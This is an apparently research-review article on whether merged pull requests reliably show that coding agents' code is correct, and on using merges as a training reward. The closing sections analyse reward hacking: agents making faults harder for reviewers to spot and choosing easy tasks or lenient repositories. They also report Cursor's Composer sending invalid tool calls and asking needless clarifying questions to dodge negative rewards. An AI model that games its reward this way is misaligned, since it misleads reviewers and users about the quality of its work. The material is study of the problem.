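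These failures differ from most of those METR's maintainers reported. A reviewer can see that code is verbose by reading the diff, but can't reliably tell from reading alone whether a program runs faster.

### Why 60% and 26% are not error rates

Qi and colleagues also sampled 30 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measurement. They couldn't run 7 of them because those fixes needed a live database or a very large build. Of the other 23, 6 achieved the claimed improvement, 4 achieved part of it, and 13 failed.

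Six of the 13 failures made the code slower. One of these, a change to the scheduling program cal.com, also made it return only half of the available time slots for one time zone. Of the other seven, five made no measurable difference, one crashed, and one didn't contain the change stated in its description.

| | Merged fixes | Rejected fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes that ran | 30 | 23 |
| Held up | 18 (60%) | 6 (26%) |
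| Improved less than required | 3 (10%) | 4 (17%) |
| Failed | 9 (30%) | 13 (57%) |
| How the researchers chose them | Changed a test, and were practical to build and time | Reported a measurement |
| Runs of each version | 12 at each of three sizes | 3 |
| Rule if the description gave a number | Reach the number | Reach half of the claimed gain |
| Rule if it gave none | At least 5% better | At least 20% better |

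If we used the merge label to predict that merged fixes held up and rejected ones didn't, we would be right about 35 of 53 fixes (66%), of which 18 were merged and 17 rejected. The odds that a fix held up would be about four times as high for merged fixes as for rejected ones, so the label would be useful but unreliable.

However, Qi and colleagues warn against comparing the two samples, and the last two rows of the table show one reason. Suppose a description claims that a fix makes the code twice as fast, and the measured speed is 1.6 times the original. In the rejected sample the fix would hold up, because a gain of 0.6 is more than half of the claimed gain of 1. In the merged sample it would fall short, unless the margin of error was wide enough to reach 2. But a fix that makes the code 8% faster, and whose description claims no number, would hold up in the merged sample and not in the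 rejected one.

The samples also contain different kinds of fixes. Only about 20% of rejected fixes reported a measurement, and those may be better or worse than the rest. The merged sample is skewed towards small, self-contained fixes, whose gains disappear easily, so Qi and colleagues think that 9 failures out of 30 may overstate the usual failure rate. For 16 of the 23 rejected fixes, the Claude model that carried out the runs had to invent a workload, which may not resemble how anyone uses the program.

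So neither 60% nor 26% is an estimate for performance fixes in general, let alone for all pull requests. The two samples do show that both kinds of error occur, since some merged fixes made programs slower and some rejected ones worked very well. One rejected fix cut the number of times a project-planning chart redrew itself by a factor of 37, though the project's maintainers may still have had good reasons to reject it.

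### Bugs that people find later

Another way to check whether a merged change is correct is to see whether someone later has to fix it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did this for 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 human ones from popular repositories.

For each merged pull request, they looked for a later one that the same repository merged within 30 days, that AIDev classed as a fix, and that edited at least one of the same files. They ignored files that change constantly, such as changelogs. Because two pull requests can edit the same file for unrelated reasons, they then used a language model to judge whether the later one fixed a problem that the earlier one had introduced. A person checked 30 of the model's positive verdicts for agents' pull requests and 30 for humans', and 27 were right in each group.

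Among the 4,505 agent merges with a full 30 days of data, 22.9% had a possible fix, but only 4.5% had a verified one after this last step. Studies that count every later "fix" to the same file as a repair of the agent's work will therefore overstate how often that work needed repair several times over.

To compare agents with people fairly, the researchers limited both groups to the same period, which left 2,012 agent merges and 4,063 human ones. Verified fixes followed 74 of the agent merges (3.68%) and 95 of the human ones (2.34%). The ratio of the odds is:

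(74 / 1,938) / (95 / 3,968) = 1.59

When the researchers compared merges only within the same repository, the ratio was 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The absolute difference is about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merges.

The shared period included only four merges from Cursor and no verified fixes for Copilot, so the comparison mostly covers Codex and Devin in the first half of 2025. It doesn't adjust for the size or type of the change. The true rates of faulty merges are probably higher for both agents and people, since the method misses bugs that took more than a month to fix, that someone fixed in a different file, or that nobody noticed.

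Of 263 verified fixes to agents' merged pull requests, the agent that wrote the original opened 69.6%, people opened 27.4%, and other agents or bots opened 3.0%. Copilot opened 95% of the fixes to its own merged pull requests, and Codex opened 59% of the fixes to its own. People opened 89.1% of the fixes to merged pull requests written by people.

These figures show who opened the pull request, but not who found the bug or told the agent how to fix it. The commits don't reliably show this either. In 76.4% of 123 pull requests with agents' fixes, every commit carried an agent's mark, but this excludes the 103 from Codex, which rarely marks its commits.

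### New warnings in merged bug fixes

Automated code checkers can find problems before anybody runs into them. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran one called SonarQube on the code before and after each of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents in Python projects, and counted the new warnings.

Of the 1,210 fixes, 190 (15.7%) introduced at least one warning. The share was 13.2% for Codex, 20.8% for Copilot, 22.5% for Cursor, 26.0% for Devin and 53.3% for Claude Code, though Claude Code's figure is based on only 15 fixes, 8 of which introduced a warning. Larger changes introduced more warnings, and the number of warnings per thousand changed lines did not differ significantly between agents.

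Of the 1,190 new warnings, 1,059 were "code smells", SonarQube's term for code that works but is harder to maintain, such as an overly complicated function or text repeated in several places. Another 83 marked code that someone should check for security problems. SonarQube classed only 48 as bugs, but gave 41 of those its highest severity. The most common bug, with 23 cases, was calling a function with the wrong number of arguments, which would usually make a Python program stop with an error when it reached that line. Claude Code's fixes contained 16 of the 23, even though there were few of them.

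Cynthia and colleagues conclude that a merge doesn't reliably reflect code quality, but their results support only the narrower claim that reviewers let through some problems that SonarQube, a free tool, can find. They didn't run SonarQube on rejected fixes, so we can't tell whether merged ones have fewer of these problems, and they had no fixes written by humans to compare with. SonarQube also doesn't check whether a fix solved the original bug.

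### How long merged code lasts

If agents' code were poor, projects might replace it quickly. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found signs of this. Projects later removed 7.33% of the functions and classes that agents had added, compared with 4.10% of those that people had added. The removed functions and classes had lasted a median of 3 days if agents had added them and 34 days if people had.

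This comparison pools different projects and different kinds of work. Pham and Ghaleb suggest that agents' code gets changed sooner partly because agents do more documentation and testing. Their data on later changes may also be incomplete. They report that only 3.36% of new files from human pull requests were ever modified, while *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found that later commits had changed about 88% of the source files that human pull requests touched. The 88% figure includes old, busy files, which people edit more often than new ones, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. Pham and Ghaleb may have seen a later change only if it was also in their dataset.

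Rahman and colleagues instead tracked every line that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 repositories, for at least five months. They compared agents with people using a hazard ratio, which here is the rate at which agents' lines were changed at any given time after the merge, divided by the rate for people's lines. Within the same repositories, the ratio was 0.83, so agents' lines lasted somewhat longer than people's.

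In that result, each pull request had equal weight. When each line had equal weight instead, the difference was no longer statistically significant, because a few enormous pull requests dominated the data. One of them contained more than 40% of all the lines from Devin.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed 182 repositories for about a year and also found no clear difference in how soon agents' and people's lines were changed. The hazard ratio was 1.11 (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). But when they counted only bug fixes, it was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

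This agrees with the higher rate of verified fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, but a newer analysis makes it less certain. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, November 2026), the researchers reanalysed their own data in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to follow a line when it moves, how much weight to give large pull requests, and whether to compare code across repositories or only within them.

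For Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code together, agents' lines of code lasted longer than people's in 42 of 44 estimates, although only 24 of those differences were statistically significant. For Devin, 40 of 44 analyses found no significant difference, but the data were too sparse to rule out a large one.

They also imitated Xia and Miller's method of counting corrections. The hazard ratio was 0.68 when they used simple keyword rules to identify which commits were corrections, and 1.37 when they used language models. Neither figure was statistically significant. After allowing for the language models' mistakes, they found that about one in four later changes fixed a defect, whether an agent or a person had written the original code.

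In the same data, people made 87.7% of all later commits that changed agents' code. This is consistent with agents opening most of the verified fixes to their own merges, because those fixes are a small part of the later work. Much of that work adds features or adapts the code to changes elsewhere.

How long code lasts is a poor measure of whether it is correct, because a buggy function can last for years if nobody uses it, and a popular feature may be rewritten within a week because people want more from it. Verified fixes are better evidence, and they suggest that agents do modestly worse.

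### How much a merge tells us

Within a month, 4.5% of agents' merges were followed by a verified fix, yet nearly half of the merged performance fixes that Qi and colleagues re-ran had made undisclosed changes to the code's behaviour. The samples are very different, but part of the contrast is probably real. Many flaws affect unusual inputs, and it may be months before anyone runs into them. A merged change that has caused no complaints may therefore still be incorrect, although its bugs may matter little to users.

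Outside METR's experiment, there is little evidence that a merge is more trustworthy when somebody has reviewed the change. Xia and Miller found that in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review, agents' lines were changed sooner relative to people's, by about 6% for each extra ten percentage points. But they counted every kind of change, not only corrections, and the six project characteristics they tested together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

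Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, across all repositories, agents' merges that later needed a fix had received slightly less review than the others. Within the same repository, however, they had received more, and a merge with ten times as many reviews and comments had 2.4 times the odds of a later fix. The most likely explanation is that difficult changes get more discussion and have more bugs. A merge with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix, which fits this explanation.

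The merge label is most informative about what a reader can judge from the diff, such as whether the project wants the change, whether it follows the project's conventions, and whether it contains an obvious mistake. It is much less informative about speed, handling of rare inputs, and anything else that a reader would have to run the code to find out. Even for qualities visible in the diff, the label is informative only if someone reviewed the change, and it also depends on the repository's habits. A rejection is weaker evidence than a merge, since even METR's careful reviewers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had merged.

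## How can merge outcomes be turned into a training signal?

Agent developers can use merge outcomes to choose which code a model imitates, to train a critic that scores the agent's work, or to reward the agent directly. Researchers have published results for the first two uses. No developer appears to have said publicly that it rewards its agent for live merges, although Cursor trains its model on other reactions from users.

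The weaknesses of the merge label don't rule out any of these uses. A noisy label can still train a good model, because random errors tend to average out over many examples. This doesn't happen with consistent errors, such as those produced when a developer merges everything their own agent writes.

### Imitating merged changes

The simplest way to train on merge outcomes is to collect merged pull requests, discard the rest, and train a model to reproduce the accepted changes. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, started with 16.4 million pull requests from about 274,000 public repositories. They kept only those marked merged or approved, which ruled out 24.5%. They also removed pull requests that changed no core source code (38.1%) and those that seemed to come from bots (25.1%). Many failed more than one of these checks, and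 18.6% passed them all.

The researchers then dropped pull requests that changed more than five source files, and took at most 2,000 from any one repository so that large projects wouldn't dominate. These steps and some limits on length left 2.0 million pull requests.

Each training example is one long text containing the pull request's title and description, the text of any linked issue, the code before the change, and the change itself. An ordinary diff locates a change by line number, which breaks if the code shifts by a line, so Zhu and colleagues rewrote each change as search-and-replace instructions. Each instruction contains a passage that occurs exactly once in the old file, followed by its replacement. They applied the instructions to the old file and kept the example only if the result exactly matched the merged version.

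The model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Training makes the following number as small as possible:

loss = − Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

The loss falls as the model assigns the merged change a higher probability. The trained model therefore tends to write the kind of edit that maintainers have accepted. The loss excludes rejected pull requests, so the model gets no examples of what maintainers turn down.

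Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from 2024, on the pull requests, then fine-tuned it on about 75,000 smaller exercises in choosing files, finding the relevant lines and writing a patch. The final model solved 30.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 17.6% for a model that had only the fine-tuning. To check whether the model had memorised answers, they compared the benchmark's issues with the training data. The model solved 25% of the fifth of issues most similar to the training data and 31% of the least similar fifth.

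We can't tell how much of the 13-point gain comes from the merge filter, because the researchers didn't train a version that included unmerged pull requests. They did train a comparison model on nearly the same amount of text from the same collection, prepared with an older method. That method also required pull requests to be merged or approved, yet the comparison model solved only 20.4%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from how the researchers prepared the data. In a test with only Python code, going back to ordinary diffs lowered the rate from 27.8% to 24.4%, and leaving out the linked issues lowered it to 25.7%.

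The model learns mostly from pull requests written by people, since most of GitHub's history predates coding agents. The bot filter looks for usernames such as those ending in "bot", so it would keep a pull request that Claude Code wrote and a developer opened. Learning from human work avoids training agents on their own output. But people often merge their own changes too, so a merge may not reflect anyone else's judgment.

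SWE-RL, a reinforcement learning method from 2025 that *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) covers, uses the same kind of history to compute a reward. The model reads an issue and the old code, reasons about the problem, and writes its own patch. Its reward is:

reward = similarity between the model's patch and the merged patch

Training then strengthens whatever reasoning led to patches like the merged one. Nobody has to write tests or run the code, but two correct patches can look very different. In the CSV example, the merged fix might call a library function that adds quotation marks. An agent that correctly adds them with a few lines of its own would get a low reward, while one that copied the merged fix but put two columns in the wrong order would get a high one.

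Later experiments suggest that text similarity is a limited reward. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared it with a reward from another language model that judged whether two patches had similar meaning. The judge's reward produced better code repair, and text similarity scores below 0.5 were unreliable. In *Satori-SWE* (2025), a reward for matching text reduced syntax errors but didn't improve the model's reasoning. A learned reward model improved performance considerably, though the patches had more syntax errors.

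### Training a critic on real outcomes

A model trained by imitation can often solve a problem without being able to identify which of its attempts is correct. When Zhu and colleagues had their model make ten attempts at each issue, at least one was correct for 41.5% of the issues, 11 percentage points more than with a single attempt. A good critic could recover some of that difference by picking the correct attempt.

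*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic on 38,241 real conversations between users and the coding agent OpenHands, split into 151,837 segments. Each segment starts with a user's request and ends when the agent reports that it has finished. The critic reads a segment, including the agent's commands and their results, and predicts how likely it is to be a success.

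To find out whether the agent's work was merged, the researchers searched each segment for the identifiers that appear when an agent creates a commit, and matched these with the commits in pull requests. They gave each linked segment its pull request's merge label and left ambiguous cases unlabelled.

A merge label is crude when several segments contribute to one pull request, so they also calculated code survival:

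survival = the segment's lines in the final merged change / all lines the segment added or modified

Suppose an agent writes 40 lines in one segment. The user dislikes the approach, so in the next segment the agent removes 30 of those lines and writes 50 new ones, all of which remain when the pull request is merged. Both segments get a merge label of 1, but their survival scores are 10/40 = 0.25 and 50/50 = 1, which shows that the second segment did the more useful work. This score measures survival only up to the merge, unlike the studies of how long merged code lasts.

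Only 6% of the segments had a merge label and 4% had a survival score. To learn from the rest, Wang and colleagues wrote 24 rubrics, which are questions about what happened in a segment. Thirteen cover the agent's behaviour, such as whether it misunderstood the request, skipped tests or kept repeating a failed action. Most of the others cover the user's reply, such as whether the user corrected the agent or asked it to undo its work. OpenAI's o3 model answered the questions for every segment without access to the pull request's outcome.

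The critic, a fairly small model with 4 billion parameters, learned to predict o3's answers for all of the segments and the outcome for the few that had one. The idea is that a critic that can recognise skipped tests or a misunderstood request needs fewer outcomes to learn to recognise success. It is also faster, taking about one second per segment compared with 17 for o3.

The rubrics were much better at predicting test results than real outcomes. When an agent had tested its work too little, it was 21 points less likely to pass SWE-bench's tests. In the real conversations, it was only 1 point less likely to succeed, which was not statistically significant, and adding features nobody had asked for went with a success rate 4 points higher. The clearest bad sign was a user asking the agent to undo its work, which went with a success rate 13 points lower. Noise would shrink all of the differences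 in real outcomes, but it is still discouraging that those outcomes barely distinguish agents that test their work from agents that don't.

### How well the critics worked

Wang and colleagues tested critics with and without the rubrics. The first column of results below is the AUC on real conversations, where each critic predicts the outcome it was trained on. The other two columns use SWE-bench Verified, where an attempt succeeds if it passes the tests. For the last column, each critic picked one of eight attempts at each task, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5.

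| Critic trained on | AUC, own real outcome | AUC, SWE-bench | Tasks solved by the chosen attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges | 0.64 | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merges and rubrics | 0.58 | 0.64 | 72.1% |
| Survival | 0.65 | 0.62 | 63.6% |
| Survival and rubrics | 0.69 | 0.62 | 73.8% |
| Benchmark data only | 0.48 (merges), 0.45 (survival) | 0.59 | 45.6% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 57.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that survival is a better training label than merging, partly because their survival critic had a higher AUC (0.69) than their merge critic (0.58). These scores aren't directly comparable, because the merge critic had to separate segments in merged pull requests from segments in unmerged ones, while the survival critic had to separate segments whose code survived completely from the others. Survival may be easier to predict from a conversation. The 0.69 is also the best result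 from three versions of the survival critic with rubrics. The AUC was 0.54 when a segment counted as a success if at least half of its code survived, and 0.51 when the critic predicted the exact share that survived.

The two critics do about equally well on SWE-bench, where both have the same target. With rubrics, the survival critic's choices solved 73.8% of the tasks and the merge critic's solved 72.1%, a difference of two or three tasks out of 148.

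Adding the rubrics made a much bigger difference. A critic trained on merges alone picked no better than chance, and the rubrics raised its result by 15 points. They also helped the survival critic work across models. When choosing among four attempts by the same model, the survival critic without rubrics beat random choice by 7.0 points for Sonnet but fell 8.1 points below it for Opus. With rubrics, it beat random choice by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. Rubrics don't guarantee a good critic, however. The version that predicted the exact share of surviving code also had them and solved only 45.6%.

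The merge critics' scores of 0.58 and 0.64 for real conversations are low. Yu and colleagues' model scored 0.741 using only context and no code, although the datasets are too different for a strict comparison.

The gain of 15.9 points over random choice applies only to the 148 tasks where some of the eight attempts succeeded and others failed. On the other 352 tasks, every choice gives the same result, so the gain across the full benchmark is about 4.7 points (15.9 × 148 / 500).

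A critic can also save computing time if the agent stops at the first attempt that scores above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the survival critic with rubrics needed an average of 1.35 attempts instead of eight, and its reported gain over random choice was 17.7 points. That gain is hard to interpret, because the critic trained only on benchmark data gained 12.9 points in the same way, even though it chose worse than random among eight attempts.

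Finally, Wang and colleagues used the outcomes to choose examples for training an agent. They fine-tuned copies of one model on equally large sets of 3,673 segments, chosen in three different ways:

| Segments used for fine-tuning | SWE-bench Verified tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 233 of 500 (46.6%) |
| Random | 231 (46.2%) |
| Highest critic scores | 239 (47.8%) |
| All code survived | 252 (50.4%) |

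The model trained on the critic's selection solved six more tasks than the original model, a difference that could easily be chance. Selecting segments by their actual survival worked better, with a gain of 19 tasks. Some of that advantage may come from the kind of work involved, since only segments where the agent committed code can have survival scores, while a random selection includes many segments without linked commits. The researchers suggest that the critic could also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, but they didn't test this.

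### Making the merge itself the reward

The most direct method skips the critic and rewards the agent for each merge. The simplest reward is:

R = 1 if someone merges the pull request

R = 0 if someone closes it without merging

Suppose the agent takes a series of actions, such as opening a file, running a test or writing a line of code. Let π(aₜ | hₜ) be the probability that the model takes action aₜ after seeing everything in the session up to that point, hₜ. This probability depends on the model's weights, θ. After each decision, a basic policy-gradient update changes the weights as follows:

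θ ← θ + η × (R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

The sum at the end gives the direction to change the weights so that all of the agent's actions in that session become more likely. The step size η is a small number that keeps any one session from changing the model too much. The baseline b is usually the average reward. If the result was better than average, R − b is positive and the actions become more likely. If it was worse, they become less likely.

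If the average merge rate is 70%, b is 0.7. A merge then multiplies the update by 0.3 and a closure multiplies it by −0.7, so each closure has more than twice the effect of a merge. This is a problem because closures often have nothing to do with the agent's code, which makes them less reliable than merges.

The update needs a record of the agent's actions, which usually only the company that runs the agent has. Public datasets such as AIDev contain the code and comments but not the steps that produced them. Outside researchers can use these datasets to train a model that imitates the changes or a critic that reads diffs, but they can't calculate the update for the original agent.

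Even a company with all the records has to decide how to handle pull requests that are still open, which have no reward yet. Counting them as 0 would penalise the agent for slow maintainers. Waiting for a decision favours projects that decide quickly, including those where developers merge their own agent's work within minutes. It also makes recent results look too good, because many merges happen almost immediately but a closure for inactivity can take a week or more.

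Each merge decision also covers many actions. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which helped Cursor with its training, describes sessions of about 50 turns that end in a single reward. Cursor writes in its notes on the Composer 2.5 model that some sessions run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that it is increasingly difficult to work out which actions deserve the credit. Cursor has begun to use targeted written feedback to help.

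Suppose an agent working on the CSV bug deletes a settings file by mistake, restores it ten steps later and then writes a good fix. If the maintainer merges the fix, the formula rewards the deletion as much as the fix. Over many attempts the effect of such mistakes should average out, since they will also occur in attempts that fail. But this takes longer when the training signal comes from merges, because a maintainer normally decides on only one attempt at each task.

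Human edits create another mismatch. If a developer rewrites half of a patch before merging it, the reward is for the combined work, but the update applies only to the agent's actions. One option is to use code survival as the reward, so an agent whose code was mostly removed before the merge would get close to 0. But this requires knowing who wrote which lines, and the 4% figure shows that this information is often missing.

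By the time a decision arrives, the company may also have replaced the model that wrote the code. The update above assumes that the actions came from the current model. If they came from an older one, the exact correction is to multiply the update by this ratio for the whole session:

probability of the actions under the current model / probability under the old model

The ratio for a session is the product of the ratios for its actions, so small differences compound. If the current model is 1% more likely to take each of 1,000 actions, the ratio is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and that session would outweigh the rest. If it is 1% less likely to take each action, the ratio is about 0.00004 and the session hardly counts. Developers can cap the ratio to keep training stable, but the correction is then no longer exact.

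Some delay occurs even without human decisions. Dzhulgakov says Cursor's system keeps updating the model while simulated sessions are still running, so the weights may have changed by the time a session ends. He thinks the loss is perhaps a few percent, and worth accepting to keep the processors busy. But a training step there takes 5 to 15 minutes, while a merge decision can take days.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

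Cursor avoids most of these difficulties by rewarding its model, Composer, for events that happen sooner than a merge. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first trains the model further on existing text and code, then uses large-scale reinforcement learning. Much of the reinforcement learning takes place in simulated coding environments, which can imitate a user's computer quite well, though the user's behavior is harder to imitate.

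Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor therefore also trains the model on real use. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor gives users the current version of Composer.
2. It collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
3. It turns their responses, such as what happens to an edit and whether the next message sounds dissatisfied, into rewards.
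4. It uses the rewards to update the model's weights.
5. It runs the new version through a set of tests and releases it if there are no significant regressions.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Most sessions are short, and feedback on an edit arrives within an hour. The data therefore come from the current model or one very close to it. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is still noisy and that they need large batches to make progress. They also warn that training on older data would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

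Merges would fit badly into this cycle because they take too long. Copilot's median time to a merge was 17.2 hours in the first AIDev release. At Cursor's fastest pace, the model would be three versions newer after that time, and more than 30 versions newer after a week.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving some users a version with the extra training and comparing the results:

| Measure | Change |
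|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied reply | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but Jackson and colleagues don't give the original rates, the number of users or any margins of error. It's also unclear whether the first two are relative changes or percentage points. If 80% of edits had stayed before, a relative increase of 2.28% would bring that to about 81.8%.

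The first two measures are also close to what Cursor rewards, so they mainly show that training achieved its immediate aim, not that the code had fewer bugs. Jackson and colleagues had to correct the reward after Composer learned to exploit it.

An edit that stays in the codebase is somewhat like a merge, because in both cases somebody has kept the agent's work. But the user may never submit the edit to a project, or may rewrite it the next day. The signal comes sooner than a merge and reflects the judgement of the user, who is often not the project's maintainer.

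### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI has come closest to describing an agent trained for what maintainers accept, by saying that codex-1 mirrors "PR preferences." OpenAI (2025) repeated this in an addendum to a safety document, but again didn't explain where the preferences came from.

In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Codex Team*, Hanson Wang, a researcher who helped train codex-1, said it was the earlier o3 model with additional reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI's reasoning models had become very good at programming competitions but weren't as good at producing code that a team would merge, so much of the extra training went into matching the taste of professional engineers. Alexander Embiricos, who leads the Codex product, compared this training to a programmer's first three years in a job, when they learn to write a good pull request description, follow the style of existing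 code and show that they have tested their work.

They also mentioned that the agent uses unit tests to check itself, and that OpenAI had to build realistic environments for training because real repositories are so messy. One startup's repository had no unit tests. But they didn't say how OpenAI scored style or taste. It could have asked engineers to compare patches, used another model as a judge, or learned from merged pull requests.

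Other companies have disclosed even less about merges. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have emphasised training on preferences for their coding agents, which leaves unclear whose preferences they used and how they measured them. Augment Code, another coding-tool maker, has described reinforcement learning from developers' natural behaviour while coding. It chose this approach because asking programmers to compare two suggestions would interrupt their work, and recording every keystroke would produce too much noise.

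Companies rarely publish the details of their rewards, so some may already use live merges without saying so. Cursor expects the feedback it gets from users to become more like a merge decision. Jackson and colleagues think agents will work longer in the background and users will check on them every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because users would be judging finished work. Cursor is adapting its training to this change, but it hasn't said that merges will be part of the reward.

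## Would training on merges favour changes that look right over changes that are right?

Training on merges would reward anything that makes a merge more likely. An agent could get more merges by writing correct code, but also by writing code whose bugs reviewers miss or by submitting the kinds of changes that projects rarely reject. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that rewards an agent for merges and then tests whether its code is correct. The closest evidence is mixed, and comes from Cursor's experience with a similar reward and from experiments that trained models on other imperfect signals.

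### A small model of the merge rate

A simple model with invented numbers shows where the problem could come from. Let q be the share of an agent's changes that are correct, d the chance that review catches a faulty change, and f the chance that review rejects a correct one. The merge rate is:

M = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)(1 − d)

The first term of the sum is the share of changes that are correct and merged, and the second is the share that are faulty and merged. With q = 0.6, d = 0.7 and f = 0.2, M is 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60, so one merge in five is faulty (0.12 / 0.60). The table shows the effect of changing one quantity at a time.

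| Change | Merge rate | Faulty share of merges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 20% |
| More of the code is correct (q rises to 0.7) | 0.65 | 14% |
| Faults are harder to spot (d falls to 0.5) | 0.68 | 29% |
| Good code is easier to accept (f falls to 0.1) | 0.66 | 18% |

All three changes raise the merge rate, so training would reinforce any of them. Lowering f is mostly welcome, since an agent could do it by following a project's conventions or explaining itself clearly. Lowering d is worrying. A fall of 0.125 in d would raise the merge rate as much as the 0.1 rise in q from better code. The table shows a larger gain from lowering d because it lowers d by 0.2. Which change training would produce depends mainly on which is easiest for the agent to learn.

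When an agent replaces a faulty change with a correct one, the chance of a merge goes from 1 − d to 1 − f, a gain of d − f. Better code raises the merge rate only while d exceeds f, and the gain shrinks as faults become harder to spot. Raising q by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the merge rate when d is 0.7, but 0.03 when d is 0.5. An agent that has learned to write less visible bugs therefore gains less from removing them.

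A developer who merges everything has d = f = 0, and those merges contain no information about correctness. The maintainers in METR's experiment were far more selective, accepting 68% of the human patches and about 4% of the patches that failed the tests. If the human patches were all correct and the failing ones all faulty, d − f was about 0.64, so training on merges by reviewers like these would reward correctness more strongly than in the example.

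Reviewers can also change while the agent stays the same. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers approved agents' pull requests 14.5 percentage points more often in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first, although the pull requests had not become smaller. This could mean a lower d, a lower f or both.

### How faults could become harder to spot

Suppose half of the faulty changes in the example have a fault visible in the diff, and reviewers catch 90% of those. The other half have a fault that shows up only on unusual inputs, and reviewers catch 50%. The average catch rate is still 0.7. For the CSV bug, a fix with a visible fault might delete the comma from "Smith, Jane", and a fix with a hidden fault might fail when a name contains quotation marks.

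Now suppose that training affects 20 of every 100 changes:

- If it corrects the visible faults, the merge rate rises from 0.60 to 0.74.
- If it replaces the visible faults with hidden ones, the merge rate rises to 0.68.
- If it corrects the hidden faults, the merge rate rises to 0.66.

Fixing faults that reviewers can see raises the merge rate most, so training on merges could improve the code a good deal. But replacing a visible fault with a hidden one raises the merge rate more than fixing a hidden fault does. The agent would get better at whatever reviewers check, with much less pressure to get the rest right.

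Some real merges contain hidden faults. For example, some merged performance fixes failed when Qi and colleagues re-ran them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that merges which later needed a fix looked nearly the same as other merges at the time of the decision, so a maintainer or a critic would have had little evidence to tell them apart.

### Easier work and more accepting repositories

An agent can also raise its merge rate without changing the quality of its code at all, by doing work that projects merge more often. In the sample that Pinna and colleagues studied, projects merged 82.1% of documentation changes and 66.1% of new features. An agent that did equal amounts of each would have a merge rate of 74.1%. If documentation made up 80% of its work, the rate would be:

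0.8 × 82.1% + 0.2 × 66.1% = 78.9%

The agent would gain 4.8 points with no increase in skill. In the model above, it would gain about as much if one in ten of its changes went from faulty to correct.

Shifts of this size happen. Documentation's share of Claude Code's pull requests fell by 23 percentage points between the early and late parts of the same data, while the share of new features rose by 18.4 points, although the sample for this agent was small. Pinna and colleagues warn that an agent that does mostly documentation work may look better than a more capable one that builds features.

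Users choose most of the tasks, which limits how far an agent could exploit this. If the agent has no influence over the task, an easy one adds noise to training but doesn't push the agent in any particular direction on average. But an agent that looks for its own work could pick typos over bugs, and one given a large request could do the simple part and leave the rest for later. Ehsani and colleagues found that unmerged pull requests tended to change more lines and files than merged ones, so cutting a request down would probably raise the agent's merge rate, whether or not the user wanted less.

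Choosing more accepting repositories could raise an agent's merge rate about three times as much as writing more documentation. Qi and colleagues found that repositories that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests merged 33% of performance fixes, while those that had merged more than 91% merged 84%. An agent that split its fixes equally between the two groups would have a merge rate of 58.5%. Sending 80% of them to the more accepting group would raise the rate to 73.8%, a gain of about 15 points, if each group's rate stayed the same.

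The rates probably wouldn't stay exactly the same, since different repositories get different fixes, and few agents choose which repositories they work in. But the company that trains an agent chooses which repositories to collect data from, and it may use merge rates to decide between two versions of a model. If one version happens to have more users who merge their own agent's work, the company could pick it even though its code is worse.

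A company that trains a model to imitate merged changes would have a related problem. Suppose two repositories each receive 100 pull requests, and one merges 95 while the other merges 40. If the company keeps only the merged ones, 70% of its examples come from the less selective repository, where a merge is weaker evidence that the code is right.

### Composer's two reward hacks

Jackson and colleagues report that when Cursor rewarded Composer for users' reactions, the model learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without writing better code.

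One of them involved tool calls, the formatted requests that Composer sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to send an invalid call when it was likely to fail at the task, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues describe these calls as deliberate, but ordinary training could produce them without any plan. Valid attempts at hard tasks mostly failed, so training made them less likely, and the share of invalid calls could grow because nothing discouraged them. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these examples and giving them a negative reward.

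The other hack was subtler because it looked like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Cursor has not published the formula, but suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user undoes it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so asking a question scores higher even if the request was clear.

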